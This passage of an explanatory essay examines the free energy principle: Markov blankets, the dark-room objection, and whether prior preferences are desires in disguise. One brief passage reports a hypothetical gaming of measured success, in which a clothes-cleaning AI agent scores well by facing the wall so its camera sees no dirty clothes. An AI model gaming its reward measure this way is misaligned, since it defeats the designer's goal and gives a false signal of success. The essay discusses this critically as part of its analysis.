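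| What we already know | Information shared by inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of chemicals across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |

Conditioning on the flow increased the dependence between the two sides. The flow depends on the difference between them, and once we know that difference, learning the value on one side tells us about the value on the other. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

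Pearson did find that a band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as the spot's radius acted as a blanket, screening the interior almost completely from whatever lay beyond. But when Pearson drew disks of the same size where there were no spots, they also had blankets, and thinner ones. The screening came from diffusion, which acts only on near neighbours, and would have occurred without any organism.

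The test is limited because it used averages over regions at single instants and because its model had no random fluctuations, which Friston's derivation assumes. It is still evidence against the claim that a blanket shows something special about the thing inside it.

Friston and colleagues respond to the general problem by defining a "thing" as whatever has the right conditional independencies. Whether a cat, for example, meets that definition is still an empirical question.

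### Organisms that grow, age and die

The derivation also requires a steady state, and organisms do not stay in one for long. A child, for example, never returns to the age of five. Colombo and Palacios (2021), in *Non-equilibrium thermodynamics and the free energy principle in biology*, argue that the principle's physical assumptions fit organisms poorly.

If we take the long-run average in step 3 literally, a person's characteristic state is death. Suppose a woman lives for 80 years and her remains last another 10,000. Her body is alive for 0.8% of that period, so being alive has a surprise of 4.84 nats and being dead has a surprise of 0.01 nats.

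Defenders can choose a shorter period. Friston and colleagues require the probabilities to stay fixed only over the timescale on which the thing exists, and a healthy adult's body temperature is steady enough over an afternoon. This is a sensible way to model an afternoon, but if the period is chosen to end before death, the derivation assumes survival and so cannot explain it.

Another option is to assign the steady state to a population. In Pearson's simulation, the field of spots settles into a statistically stable pattern while individual spots form and die. Half of the spots that died did so within 555 time units. The population stays steady as long as births keep pace with deaths, so no spot has to do anything about its own death.

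### Replacing states with paths

The path-based version avoids several of these problems by considering whole histories. It replaces the surprise of a state with the surprise of a path, called its action:

A(x[τ]) = −ln p(x[τ] | x₀)

Here x[τ] is everything the system does up to time τ, and x₀ is its starting state. Friston and colleagues show that if inside and outside do not influence each other directly and their random fluctuations are independent, then their paths are independent given the blanket's path and the starting states. The proof does not assume a steady state or the condition on circulation. In the example of the two office colleagues, being given the blanket's path and the starting states means knowing every notice ever posted and how each colleague felt at the start. That record includes yesterday's cake, so you can learn nothing more about one colleague's mood from the other's.

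The path-based version repairs step 5 well, and Pearson's experiment does not count against it, since the experiment tested single instants. This version can accommodate mortality because low surprise no longer means remaining in the states of a living thing, but for the same reason it is no longer an argument about staying alive. The path of least action is the one a system follows when its random fluctuations take their most likely value, zero. For an adult mayfly, that path involves mating and dying, often within a day. Surviving until the following month would be a much more surprising path.

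Reading the path as inference requires further assumptions. Friston and colleagues must assume that the system's own fluctuations are vanishingly small in order to describe both internal and active paths as descending free energy. They call such systems "precise particles" and suggest that living things are among them, because large bodies average out the fluctuations of their parts.

Friston and colleagues call the common claim that the principle explains how living things resist disorder "disingenuous". The second law of thermodynamics applies to closed systems, and organisms are open. Without an extra assumption, nothing in the derivation makes a system's entropy low. They therefore use low entropy to define a special class of systems, whereas in the older argument it was supposed to follow from persistence.

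### A stone, a candle flame and a thermostat

A stone meets the strict conditions if we idealize it slightly. Its outer layer exchanges heat with the air and with the layer beneath, which in turn exchanges heat with the core. If we treat these exchanges as equal in both directions and add independent fluctuations, we get the chain of four variables from Biehl and colleagues, with an exact blanket and no circulation. Using their numbers, if the outer layer is 3 degrees above its average, the air is most likely 1.5 degrees above its own average and the core 1 degree. Multiplying the core's most likely deviation by 1.5 therefore gives the best estimate of the air's deviation, so the core encodes a belief about the air temperature in the sense of the newer lemma.

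Friston and colleagues restrict the straightforward use of the principle to systems with more internal and active states than sensory ones. A large stone has enough layers to meet this condition, so it counts as self-evidencing even though it does nothing to avoid an approaching hammer.

A candle flame has a better claim to look after itself, because it melts the wax that feeds it and recovers from a light draught. In 2013 Friston said that a flame has no Markov blanket. Friston and colleagues now contrast "candle flames and concierges" as systems with high and low entropy, just after saying that their derivation applies to both kinds. Whether the flame has a blanket seems to depend on the choice of variables. If we follow individual molecules, as Friston did, the boundary is lost as they move away. If we follow the temperature and the concentration of gases at fixed places, the flame resembles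 Pearson's spots, and we should expect a thick enough band of air to screen it from its surroundings, just as it would screen an empty patch of air beside the flame.

Pearson also fitted a variational free energy to the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards. A crude measure of how far a spot's profile differed from the average followed almost the same curve, and the equations governing the chemicals contain no beliefs. The rise and fall in free energy therefore does not show that the spots were inferring anything.

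The thermostat is the only one of the three that someone built to regulate something, and it fits the state-based version worst. The room warms a metal strip, the strip moves a switch, the switch controls a heater, and the heater warms the room, so influence runs one way around a ring. Aguilera and colleagues found that weakly coupled rings can have blankets, but one-way influence produces the circulation that the derivation rules out. Their result is only a rough guide here, because a real thermostat switches on and off. The thermostat is also too small to meet the size requirement that the stone meets, because it has only one sensory, one active and one internal state. It does count as a thing under the path-based version.

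A thermostat preserves the temperature of the room, not itself. If its owner could set it high enough, it would keep the heater running until its own casing melted.

If the stone is self-evidencing, then self-evidencing cannot explain why a cat jumps out of the way of a car. The cat jumps because it has a nervous system that predicts the car's path, muscles that act on the prediction, and ancestors that avoided hazards. The principle gives us a common notation for the cat and the stone, but the explanation has to come from the facts about the cat that we express in that notation. The principle's defenders nearly agree. When Friston and colleagues ask whether their description is useful in itself, they answer "probably no".

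### Which steps survive

| Step | What survives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A lasting system keeps to characteristic states | True over a chosen period, or for a population | A steady state for that period or population |
| 2. Its entropy is low | True of some systems, but a blanket and a steady state do not imply it | Narrow bounds on the system's states |
| 3. Average surprise over time equals entropy | True | Ergodicity, which a whole life violates |
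| 4. Average free energy is at least as high as average surprise | True | A well-defined model |
| 5. A blanket separates inside from outside | True of whole paths; at a single instant, exact only in special cases | No direct influence across the blanket, independent fluctuations and known starting states |
| 6. The flow runs towards more probable states, with circulation | True, with a correction term if R varies from state to state | A steady state and Gaussian fluctuations without memory |
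| 7. The inside infers and the active states act | The original lemma is false; the newer one holds by definition for the most likely states | No circulation between the external and sensory states and the rest; for actual paths to follow, tiny fluctuations |

These failures concern the attempt to derive free-energy minimization from persistence. Biehl and colleagues explicitly exempt work that starts by assuming that an agent minimizes free energy.

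## The dark-room objection and the reply that surprise depends on the model

The dark-room problem is that an agent that acts to minimize surprise should favor a dark, silent, empty room, because nothing happens there and so nothing improbable happens. Yet most animals avoid such rooms, and one that stayed in one permanently would starve. Either real agents do not minimize surprise, or the objection relies on the wrong meaning of "surprise". Defenders of the free energy principle take the second view.

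### Thornton's dilemma

The exchange began with Thornton's (2010) letter, *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle*, which does not mention a dark room. Thornton asked where an agent's model comes from. Any sensation could have many different causes, and he could find no rule in the principle for deciding which kinds of cause an agent can represent. Friston had suggested that systems do better when their internal structure matches the causal structure of their environment. Thornton thought this circular, because it lets an agent form a matching structure only if it already has one. He also doubted that free energy added anything, since minimizing surprise seemed to be a sufficient explanation.

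In *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, Friston (2010) answered that prior beliefs resolve the ambiguity of sensations, and that learning and natural selection improve the form of the model. He added that free energy matters because an agent can calculate it but cannot calculate surprise. That last answer is fair, but it concerns how an agent might reduce surprise, and Thornton also wanted to know why reducing surprise should lead to sensible behaviour.

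*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) illustrates how surprise depends on the model. The paper is a dialogue in which Thornton speaks as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Andy Clark as a philosopher. Thornton imagines going to watch a football match and finding all the players running around the edge of the pitch, which is very improbable for a football match. He then decides that he is at an athletics meeting, where the same sight is ordinary.

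His surprise has fallen and he has understood what is going on, but he could understand it only because he already knew about athletics meetings. A spectator who concluded that a spell compels footballers to run in ovals would be just as unsurprised. Surprise reduction produces sensible behaviour only if we measure surprise against a sensible model, so it cannot by itself explain where that model came from.

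Thornton sees only two ways to fill the gap, and he thinks both fail.

- If an agent may hold any model at all, then some model makes whatever it does unsurprising. "Agents reduce surprise" becomes true by definition and rules nothing out.
- If the agent has no substantive model and works from raw data, the probabilities are just the frequencies with which the data arrive. The claim now has content, but it implies that the agent should block its senses, or go to the least stimulating place nearby and never leave.

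The second agent ends up in the dark because, after it has seen only black for long enough, black has a frequency of 1 and a surprise of 0, and living outside the room cannot lower its surprise any further.

Thornton allowed that the idea might still have value. He asked whether surprise reduction belonged to a larger set of principles, with the others supplying what it lacked. Friston replied that surprise reduction needed no other principle.

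### Four camera robots

Later in the dialogue, Thornton imagines four robots whose job is to film football from good angles. All four minimize surprise, but each assigns probabilities to its camera input differently. A blob of pink pixels then appears in the top right corner of the picture.

| Robot | What determines the probability of a pixel's colour | Surprise at the blob | What the robot does |
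|---|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | Light falling on solid objects in a stadium | Intermediate, since pink is possible but unlikely | Moves around to sharpen the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier |
| MIN2 | The statistics of the image itself, which make a picture composed of blobs the most probable kind | Very low | Nothing |
| MIN3 | The texture of neighbouring pixels, with plain areas improbable | High | Wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
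| MIN4 | Events in the world as people understand them, including the rules of football | Extremely high, because the blob is a pink elephant on the pitch | Flees to somewhere more predictable |

MIN3 has found the equivalent of a dark room in its view of a flag. MIN4 has by far the best model of its surroundings, but it is no better as a camera, because it doesn't film the elephant, which any broadcaster would want. None of the four films the match, because none of their models makes a well-framed shot of football probable. A designer who wanted such shots would have to make them probable in the model.

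Clark thinks the choice of model is less free than Thornton suggests. If robots that crash or hide leave no successors, selection will favour some ways of assigning probabilities over others. Friston agrees and says that, of the infinitely many possible models, only one has the lowest average free energy, and evolution or a robot designer would select it.

Clark then asks what task the robots are competing at. Picking a winner requires a task and a period over which to average, and he cannot find either in the free energy principle. Friston answers that the task is to minimize free energy over time, "nothing more, and nothing less". He adds that an agent that minimizes free energy at every moment also minimizes the average.

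This answer has two weaknesses. First, the action that most reduces free energy now can increase it later. Second, by Friston's standard, MIN2 looks like a strong candidate, because it has very low surprise and achieves this without effort. A designer would scrap MIN2 for failing to film, but that standard doesn't come from free energy. Friston could reply that a motionless robot eventually drains its battery, but a flat battery is surprising only if the robot's model makes a charged one probable, and someone has to build that into the model too.

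Clark's other example is a wood where many species live, each adapted to it in a different way. He doubts that it makes sense to call one of them the optimal inhabitant. Friston says that we could in principle measure each creature's sensations and rank the creatures by average surprise. Those that kept their surprise low only briefly would score worse. This works only if death counts as surprising, which depends on the standard we choose, as it did for the fish on the fishmonger's slab.

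Thornton compares surprise to length in the theory of relativity, because both depend on the observer. He asks how there could then be a unique best agent for each environment. Friston accepts the comparison and thinks this relativity resolves the dark-room problem.

### Variability and surprise

Friston's reply is that the objection confuses two quantities. H(s) is the variability, or entropy, of the agent's sensory input, and it depends only on what arrives. H(s|m) is the average surprise of that input under the agent's model, m. If f(s) is how often the agent receives observation s, and p(s|m) is the probability its model gives to s, then:

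H(s) = −Σ f(s) ln f(s)

H(s|m) = −Σ f(s) ln p(s|m)

Statisticians call the second quantity a cross-entropy. It equals the first plus a divergence:

H(s|m) = H(s) + KL[f(s) || p(s|m)]

Average surprise is therefore never lower than variability, and the gap between them measures how poorly the agent's sensory states fit its model. A dark room reduces variability, H(s), to zero, but the free energy principle concerns average surprise given the model, H(s|m).

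Suppose an agent can make four observations, and its model assigns each a probability. The agent can either forage or sit in the dark room.

| | Probability under the model | Frequency when foraging | Frequency in the dark room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Searching | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hungry | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dark and still | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| **Variability of the input (nats)** | | 1.03 | 0 |
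| **Average surprise (nats)** | | 1.05 | 3.91 |

The forager's life is varied but fits its model closely, so its average surprise is only 0.02 nats above its variability. In the dark room nothing varies, but every moment has a surprise of −ln 0.02, or 3.91 nats, so an agent with this model would leave.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, draw the same distinction and call the dark-room problem a misapprehension about the word "surprise". They say that agents have prior beliefs, some from natural selection and some from experience, that make states such as dehydration improbable. They also separate why an agent leaves the dark room from why it looks for anything new, and H(s|m) explains only why it leaves.

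The reply implies that an agent with a different model would stay in the dark room, and Friston says that such agents exist, giving the example of troglophiles, animals that have evolved to live in places like caves. We can imitate one by raising the probability of "dark and still" to 0.9 and shrinking the other three in proportion. The dark room then has a surprise of 0.11 nats, and foraging has an average of 3.33. The dark room becomes less surprising than foraging when the probability of "dark and still" rises above about 0.26.

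Cave animals only partly fit the thought experiment, because they live in the dark but move around and eat. Clark more carefully describes a species that does best in a dark but nutrient-rich place. Only an organism that needed no food could live in the bare room of the original objection.

### A model that disagrees with the agent's life

In the argument from persistence, H(s) and H(s|m) were equal because the model was a record of how such systems live. By that standard, a creature that had always lived in the dark room would have no surprise at all. The agent will leave the room only if its model can differ from how it actually lives.

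The probabilities an agent's model assigns can plausibly differ from how often the agent actually meets those conditions, since an animal inherits much of its model from ancestors that lived elsewhere and a robot gets its model from a designer. When they differ, persistence no longer guarantees low surprise. An agent could last for years in conditions to which its model assigns a very low probability, as people in prison do.

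The model must also change little with experience. Suppose the agent's probabilities carry the weight of 100 past observations, two of them dark and still, and each further hour adds one more. If someone locks this agent in the dark room for 33 hours and then opens the door, it will stay, even though the room is no better than before. By then 35 of its 133 observations are dark and still, so the room's surprise is 1.335 nats, just below the average of 1.336 for foraging.

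Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe the same danger with thirst. An agent that predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink" could treat a long spell without water as evidence that the prediction is false. So some predictions would have to survive contrary evidence. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) argue that this can't be the whole answer either, because people stop drinking when they learn that the water is unsafe or when they begin a religious fast. We could add exceptions for these cases, but no one is born knowing about fasts. With enough exceptions, Sun and Firestone say, the prediction would only describe our actions after the fact and no longer explain what causes them.

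### Rollercoasters and poetry

Sun and Firestone direct their version of the objection at predictive processing, a family of theories according to which the mind's core aim is to minimize errors in its predictions about its experience. In their version, prediction error takes the place of surprise.

An obvious reply to the dark-room objection is that hunger would drive anyone out of the room. But Klein points out in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until you die.

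Whether this defeats the reply depends on what the model is for. If an agent uses its model to forecast the next moment from the present one, then after several hungry hours in the dark it might give another hungry hour a probability of 0.99, which is a surprise of 0.01 nats. But if the model describes how often a creature of this kind is hungry in general, as in the four-observation example, hunger has a probability of 0.18 and a surprise of 1.71 nats. Klein is right if surprise is measured against the forecast, so Friston's reply works only if surprise is measured against the general description and that description guides action even when the forecast is perfect.

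Klein is not persuaded that any version of the theory does all this. In predictive coding, the brain passes on only the errors in its predictions, and Klein argues that solutions within this framework either fail to fit the evidence or require too much computation. He thinks the free energy principle might escape the problem, but only by becoming a highly idealized model that is literally false.

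Another reply is that an agent leaves the room because exploring now will improve its predictions later. Sun and Firestone accept that this explains some behaviour, but they point out that people also dance, give to charity, ride rollercoasters and read poetry. Someone who has ridden a rollercoaster many times doesn't ride it again to get better at predicting it. Sun and Firestone's second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, adds two examples. A person who rereads a favourite poem, already knowing every line, has little left to learn from it, and a terminally ill patient who finally takes a longed-for trip has little time to use what they learn.

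The second letter also describes a modified dark room, where a drip supplies the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat keeps the temperature ideal, and other equipment meets the body's remaining needs. Most people would walk out of this "Homeostatic Room", even though it fulfills every bodily expectation. A defender can plausibly reply that people also expect to see their friends and go on hikes, but the defender has to add something to the model each time we change the room.

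### The charge that the reply fits any behaviour

Sun and Firestone do not deny that Friston's reply gets the agent out of the room. If an agent predicts that it will not linger in dark rooms, then lingering produces error and leaving removes it. They object that the same reasoning works for everything else. By that reasoning, we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and we give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds.

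Sun and Firestone compare the appeal to "self-prediction" to a dispute in psychology. B.F. Skinner held that reinforcement, or reward, explains human behaviour. Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when alone and that children imitate the noises of cars and aeroplanes, though nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that such behaviour is self-reinforcing. Chomsky replied that this was either false, if talking to oneself isn't really rewarding, or trivially true, if "reinforcing" just means whatever people go on doing. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to self-prediction. Either it is false that we have predictions about how long we linger in rooms, or it is trivially true, because we can credit ourselves with a prediction to match anything we do.

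This is Thornton's dilemma, except that his agent without a model went into the dark, while theirs may simply lack the predictions that the reply assigns to it.

The charge drew two published replies. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that agents predict favourable outcomes and act to make them come true. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, rely mainly on exploration and concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They do not regard this as a failure, because they consider the free energy principle a framework, not a hypothesis, and think we should judge it by the testable models built with it.

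Sun and Firestone find it "a little too clever" to defend free-energy minimization as a framework rather than a falsifiable hypothesis. Reinforcement is not a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the claim that it accounts for everything about us can be false, and psychologists came to reject it. Likewise, we can ask which mental phenomena the free energy framework helps to explain. The objection seems right to us, because a framework that can't be tested directly still has to be useful. But it does not apply to a defender who claims only that the framework is useful for some things, such as explaining eye movements, and Seth and colleagues mostly offer evidence of this kind.

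Despite the charge against it, the reply about models does remove the contradiction. According to the objection, minimizing surprise implies staying in the dark room. A single counterexample is enough to refute that, and the four-observation example provides one, since its agent minimizes surprise by leaving.

Explaining why a real animal leaves is harder. If an animal walks out of a dark room, we can say its model gave the room a probability of 0.02, but we could have said 0.9 if it had stayed. Sun and Firestone are right as long as we infer the model from the behaviour we want to explain, because the reply then predicts nothing.

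The reply can be tested by estimating the model independently of the behavior it is used to predict. A biologist could track beetles in the wild for a month, estimate from this how probable darkness is under their model, and then predict which of two unfamiliar chambers they will enter. If beetles that spend 95% of their time in the dark choose the lit chamber, either the estimated model or the idea that beetles minimize surprise is wrong. The biologist can always adjust the model afterwards, but having to do so after every experiment would count against the idea.

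Explanations in terms of desires have the same weakness, because we can attribute any action to a desire to do it. We still accept them because desires carry over across situations. Someone who has turned down three parties because she hates crowds will probably turn down a fourth. Likewise, a model that explains why an agent left one room should help us predict what the agent will do in the next.

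Once we fix a model in advance, the reply can also be wrong. *The Problems with Prediction* separates the worry about the dark room from the worry that surprise minimizers would lead impoverished lives, and quotes awkward cases from Gershman and Daw. They ask whether a person who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so improbable for her. If her model gives sudden wealth a probability of one in a thousand, its surprise is 6.91 nats, compared with 3.91 for the dark room in our example. To minimize surprise, she should therefore sit in the dark rather than cash the ticket.

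A defender can answer that she also has deeper expectations, perhaps inherited, of comfort and plenty. That may be true, but the defender then has to specify those expectations and their weight before we find out what she does with the ticket.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, points out that describing a phenomenon with mathematical precision does not show that you have found the mechanism behind it. Even a model that made all the right predictions could therefore be wrong about the mechanism. For example, a beetle with a simple reflex that turns it away from light could pass the biologist's test without representing any probabilities.

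Friston thinks the principle has some content before anyone specifies a model. He says in the dialogue that minimizing surprise may be a truism, but that free energy explains how agents do it and implies that adaptive agents must perform some kind of perceptual inference. Thornton does not see how a particular way of bounding surprise could bear on whether reducing it makes anything live longer. The need for inference also doesn't determine which room an agent will choose, because two agents can perform equally good inference with models that lead them to opposite choices.

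The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated the objection in a 2024 book, writing that the limited appeal of the dark room shows there is more to perception and action than reducing surprise. Lundh (2026), in a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, replies that surprise is always relative to a model and that human models favour light over darkness. Lundh thinks the objection plainly fails, but also that it points to the need for a much more detailed understanding of generative models, which is close to what Thornton asked for in 2010.

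Artificial agents are easier to test than beetles, because someone wrote at least part of the agent's model before it acted. We could use the table above to work out, without watching the agent, that it will leave the dark room. Thornton expected computer simulations of this kind to settle the matter eventually.

But an agent that avoids rooms that are improbable under its model may still not end up anywhere useful. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the dark-room problem to AI agents that maximize internal rewards, for which a high-reward state can serve as the dark room. In its example, an agent earns rewards by cleaning dirty clothes. If the designer measured success by how few dirty clothes appeared on the agent's camera, the agent could score very well by facing the wall instead of cleaning.

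## Prior preferences and the charge that they are desires under another name

The agent with four possible observations leaves the dark room because its model gives "dark and still" a probability of only 0.02, but 33 hours locked inside are enough to make it stay. After 4,800 hours (200 days) of confinement, "dark and still" makes up 4,802 of the model's 4,900 observations.

| | Original model | Model refitted after 200 days |
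|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dark and still" | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Surprise of the dark room (nats) | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Average surprise of foraging (nats) | 1.05 | 4.94 |

When the door opens, the agent stays inside. Its learning has worked, since the refitted model accurately describes its recent experience. An agent that revises every expectation in this way will get used to anything that lasts long enough, including conditions that are killing it.

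*Active inference* reports simulated agents that played a game with a Frisbee to find and holes to avoid, and that learned their preferences from what they encountered. Some came across holes first and learned to seek them out, because nothing in their model marked holes as bad.

To leave such places reliably, an agent needs some expectations that resist the evidence.

### Controlled optimism

Van de Cruys and colleagues answered Sun and Firestone by appealing to optimistic predictions, which have this resistance built in. During a famine, for example, an animal's body may keep expecting adequate glucose. The expectation is wrong, so prediction error persists until the animal finds food and makes the prediction true.

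Whether an expectation gives way or drives action depends on its precision, which is how reliable the agent takes a signal to be. If the expectation and the sensory reading are both bell curves, the updated belief is their average, weighted by precision:

updated belief = (Π_m × m + Π_o × o) / (Π_m + Π_o)

Here m is the expected value, o is the sensed value, and Π_m and Π_o are their precisions. Suppose an animal expects a glucose level of 5 and senses a level of 3. If the expectation has nine times the precision of the reading, the updated belief is 4.8, which leaves a gap of 1.8 between belief and reading that the animal can close by eating. If the reading has nine times the precision of the expectation, the belief drops to 3.2, and the animal has largely accepted the low glucose level.

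According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, some bodily predictions have high precision from birth. Habits gain precision through repetition, and people pick up other firm expectations from parents and peers. The ranking of these expectations can change, as in a hunger striker, where a political expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily one.

The optimistic expectations also have to stay close to what actually happens. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebo experiments in which people who confidently expect pain relief get some, with effects that reach the spinal cord. Changing how confident people are changes the size of the effect. Those who expect too much are soon disappointed and trust their later expectations less. These results are good evidence that confident expectations can change the body, but weaker evidence that the same process makes people act, such as by going out to buy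 lunch, because a placebo works without the patient having to go and find anything.

### Changing the prediction instead

An animal with a failing prediction could change the prediction. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, illustrate Klein's objection with a starving person who could revise the prediction that they eat when hungry instead of finding food. This would reduce prediction error, though it would eventually kill them.

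Making the prediction unrevisable blocks that escape, but then the agent needs a long list of exceptions for cases like unsafe water. Klein later argued, as Junker and colleagues recount, that a theory that includes desires handles such cases more easily, because someone who hears that her tap water is contaminated can keep her other beliefs and just come to prefer bottled drinks.

Klein also objects that if what we perceive is the brain's best current prediction, and we act by predicting that we have already reached our goal, then we would have to hallucinate the goal to move towards it, which he calls absurd. A theory based on predictions about actions avoids this difficulty, since the organism can then perceive both its problem and its progress accurately.

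Passing on only prediction errors also requires extra computation. In his 2020 note, Klein imagines someone who opens her front door and sees an elephant. Suppose her brain has 1,024 equally likely possibilities to consider. If the error signal distinguishes only right from wrong, she will need about 500 guesses on average to reach "elephant", whereas a direct 10-bit message would identify it immediately. A richer error signal reduces the number of guesses but saves less bandwidth. Klein accepts that saving bandwidth is sometimes worth the extra guesses, for instance in learning from rewards, but it does not seem worthwhile when someone must react quickly, for example to an approaching lion.

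The best reply to the objection about motivation is that precision makes Klein's long list of exceptions unnecessary. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, Andy Clark answers that the brain treats predictions that keep us alive as highly precise because they are deeply ingrained. Changes in precision between situations explain why the same glass of water attracts us on one day and not on another. Clark adds that theories with separate utilities and probabilities must explain this too, and are no better placed to do so.

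Kiverstein and colleagues try to explain where the precision comes from. They borrow the term "first priors" for the brain's most protected predictions, such as a core body temperature between 36.5 and 37.5°C. Because this temperature is normally stable, the brain can predict it very reliably, and any deviation automatically gets high precision. They admit that bodily needs cannot explain thrill-seekers, who risk their lives for fun, so they extend first priors to a person's habits and skills. Feelings, which register how things are going for the body, help adjust precision as circumstances change.

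This works well for temperature but badly for food. Someone who has gone hungry most days of her life has not been fed reliably. If stability confers precision, her expectation of food should be weak, and hunger should move her less than it moves a well-fed person, which seems unlikely. A defender can answer that she inherited the precision rather than learned it. That is plausible, but then natural selection has fixed what she pursues, and minimizing prediction error explains only how she pursues it.

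### A set point in place of a forecast

In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) use a simulated active-inference agent to trace the paradox mainly to the long-standing belief that agents should encode accurate models of the world. They think this belief mistakes what models are for, and they associate it with cognitivism, the tradition that treats thinking as computation over internal representations. In *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017), they had already simulated an agent that steers towards light using a model that barely resembles its surroundings.

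This makes sense in control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) cites a paper in which Baltieri and Buckley treat PID control as active inference with a linear generative model. A PID controller is a standard industrial device that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

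Suppose a driver sets a car's cruise control to 100 km/h. When the car slows to 92 on a hill, the controller opens the throttle. The controller's model can be said to "expect" 100 km/h, and the controller acts to remove the error. The model describes driving poorly because it contains no hills. But if the controller learned from experience to expect 92 on this road, it would no longer correct the slowdown. On this reading, the 0.02 in the dark-room example is a set point, a target value that a controller acts to maintain. Replacing it with 0.98 because the room has been dark for 200 days is the same mistake as changing the cruise control's setting to 92 because the car slowed on a hill.

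Defenders can accept most of this, since Van de Cruys and colleagues already ask for predictions that are optimistic and only "sufficiently realistic". They would still want to call the set point a prediction. *The Way You Go Depends A Good Deal On Where You Want*, a forum post, defends the word most directly, in response to a complaint that nobody freezing outdoors "predicts" being comfortable in any ordinary sense, so a fixed set point is the better description. In its account, the prediction is about the future. The person believes that she is cold now, is starting to walk indoors and will soon be warm. If she goes in, all three beliefs turn out to be correct.

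The defence that prior preferences are optimistic predictions works as long as the agent can make them come true, as when a cold animal has a warm house nearby. In a famine, "I will soon be fed" is false day after day, and a competent forecaster would stop predicting it. An animal that keeps looking for food anyway is treating being fed as a set point rather than a forecast, and optimism was supposed to explain exactly this case.

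The control-theoretic reading is also limited, because a controller such as cruise control cannot plan a route to a petrol station. An agent that has to find food in unfamiliar country needs accurate beliefs about the country as well as a fixed target for how full its stomach should be. Evidence about the country has to change the beliefs but not the target.

### One state or two

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief that doesn't match the world ought to change, while a person whose desire doesn't match the world has a reason to change the world. Van de Cruys and colleagues deny any essential difference between the two, and describe direction of fit as "a constant negotiation" that depends on precision. Their example is a child who aims to be brilliant at maths, discovers that she isn't, and revises her expectation, which had worked like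 a goal and now works like a belief.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) argues that one prediction cannot serve as both a belief and a desire at the same time. Precision is zero-sum, because giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. In the glucose example, an animal that gives its expectation a weight of 0.9 keeps its goal but believes that its level is 4.8 when the reading is 3, so it underestimates how badly it needs to eat.

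Movement raises the same difficulty. On the predictive account, someone reaches for a mug by predicting that her hand is already there and giving less weight to signals that it isn't. But people monitor their hands as they reach, and they correct the movement if something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* cites this as a reason to doubt that a single prediction can replace separate beliefs and goals. Yon and colleagues also point to people with addictions, who can expect little pleasure from a drug and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

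Sun and Firestone think that calling predictions "optimistic" reintroduces desires. To be optimistic is roughly to predict that what you want will happen, so we need to know what someone wants before we can tell which of her predictions are optimistic. An optimistic prediction might be a feast with friends for most people, but a day of solitary meditation for an ascetic.

Pessimistic predictions are a harder case for the claim that predictions fulfil themselves. Suppose a woman going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. On that claim, her prediction should make her drink more, and her friends, who now share it, should help her do so. A defender could reply that the prediction has too little precision to drive action, but precision was supposed to measure reliability, and she may have years of evidence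 for the prediction and be almost certain of it.

Junker and colleagues argue that the dispute runs together two different theories. In the older one, optimistic predictions do everything, and the objections above apply in full. The newer one dates from 2015, when Friston and co-authors introduced expected free energy as a way of scoring plans. Agents of this kind keep three tables:

- A: which observations each state of the world tends to produce.
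- B: how each action changes the state.
- C: which outcomes the agent prefers.

Experience updates A and B, but the standard versions have no rule for updating the preferences in C. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red in a world where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Suppose it now gives blue a probability of 0.99 in its forecasts and 0.1 in its preferences. Another blue observation then has a surprise of 0.01 nats under its forecasts and 2.30 nats under its preferences.

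An agent with separate tables can also spend 200 days in the dark room and keep its goal. It can learn to forecast darkness with 98% confidence while C still assigns darkness a probability of 0.02. If it also knows it can reach food, it will give staying a poor score and leave as soon as the door opens.

The newer theory escapes the dark room, but Junker and colleagues say it does so by including desires. The preferred outcomes guide the choice of action and do not change when beliefs about the world change, which is how we would normally recognize a desire. Predictive processing can then explain more of what people do, but it loses the simplicity of having only one kind of mental state.

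Defenders answer that the preference distribution C is itself a belief. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write in their textbook, in a passage Junker and colleagues quote, that an agent with expected free energy has an implicit prior belief that it will realize its preferences. Lundh finds this hard to apply to bacteria, because beliefs about what is likely seem to need more complex representations than a single cell has. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in Bayesian statistics means any probability distribution, and that calling a distribution a belief does not give it the direction of fit of an ordinary belief.

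Some philosophers think that a prediction cannot be a desire because predictions, unlike desires, are true or false. But *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* argues that a prediction of reward could be a desire. If that is right, calling preferences "predictions" would not show that they aren't desires.

For artificial agents of this design, the charge is fairly easy to confirm, because the program contains a table of targets that learning does not change. That table functions as a desire, whatever the programmer calls it. Defenders can still point to one real advantage, since the agent measures its goals and the value of information in the same units and can add them into one score. Whether brains contain a similar separate table is a question for neuroscience.

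### Where the preferences come from

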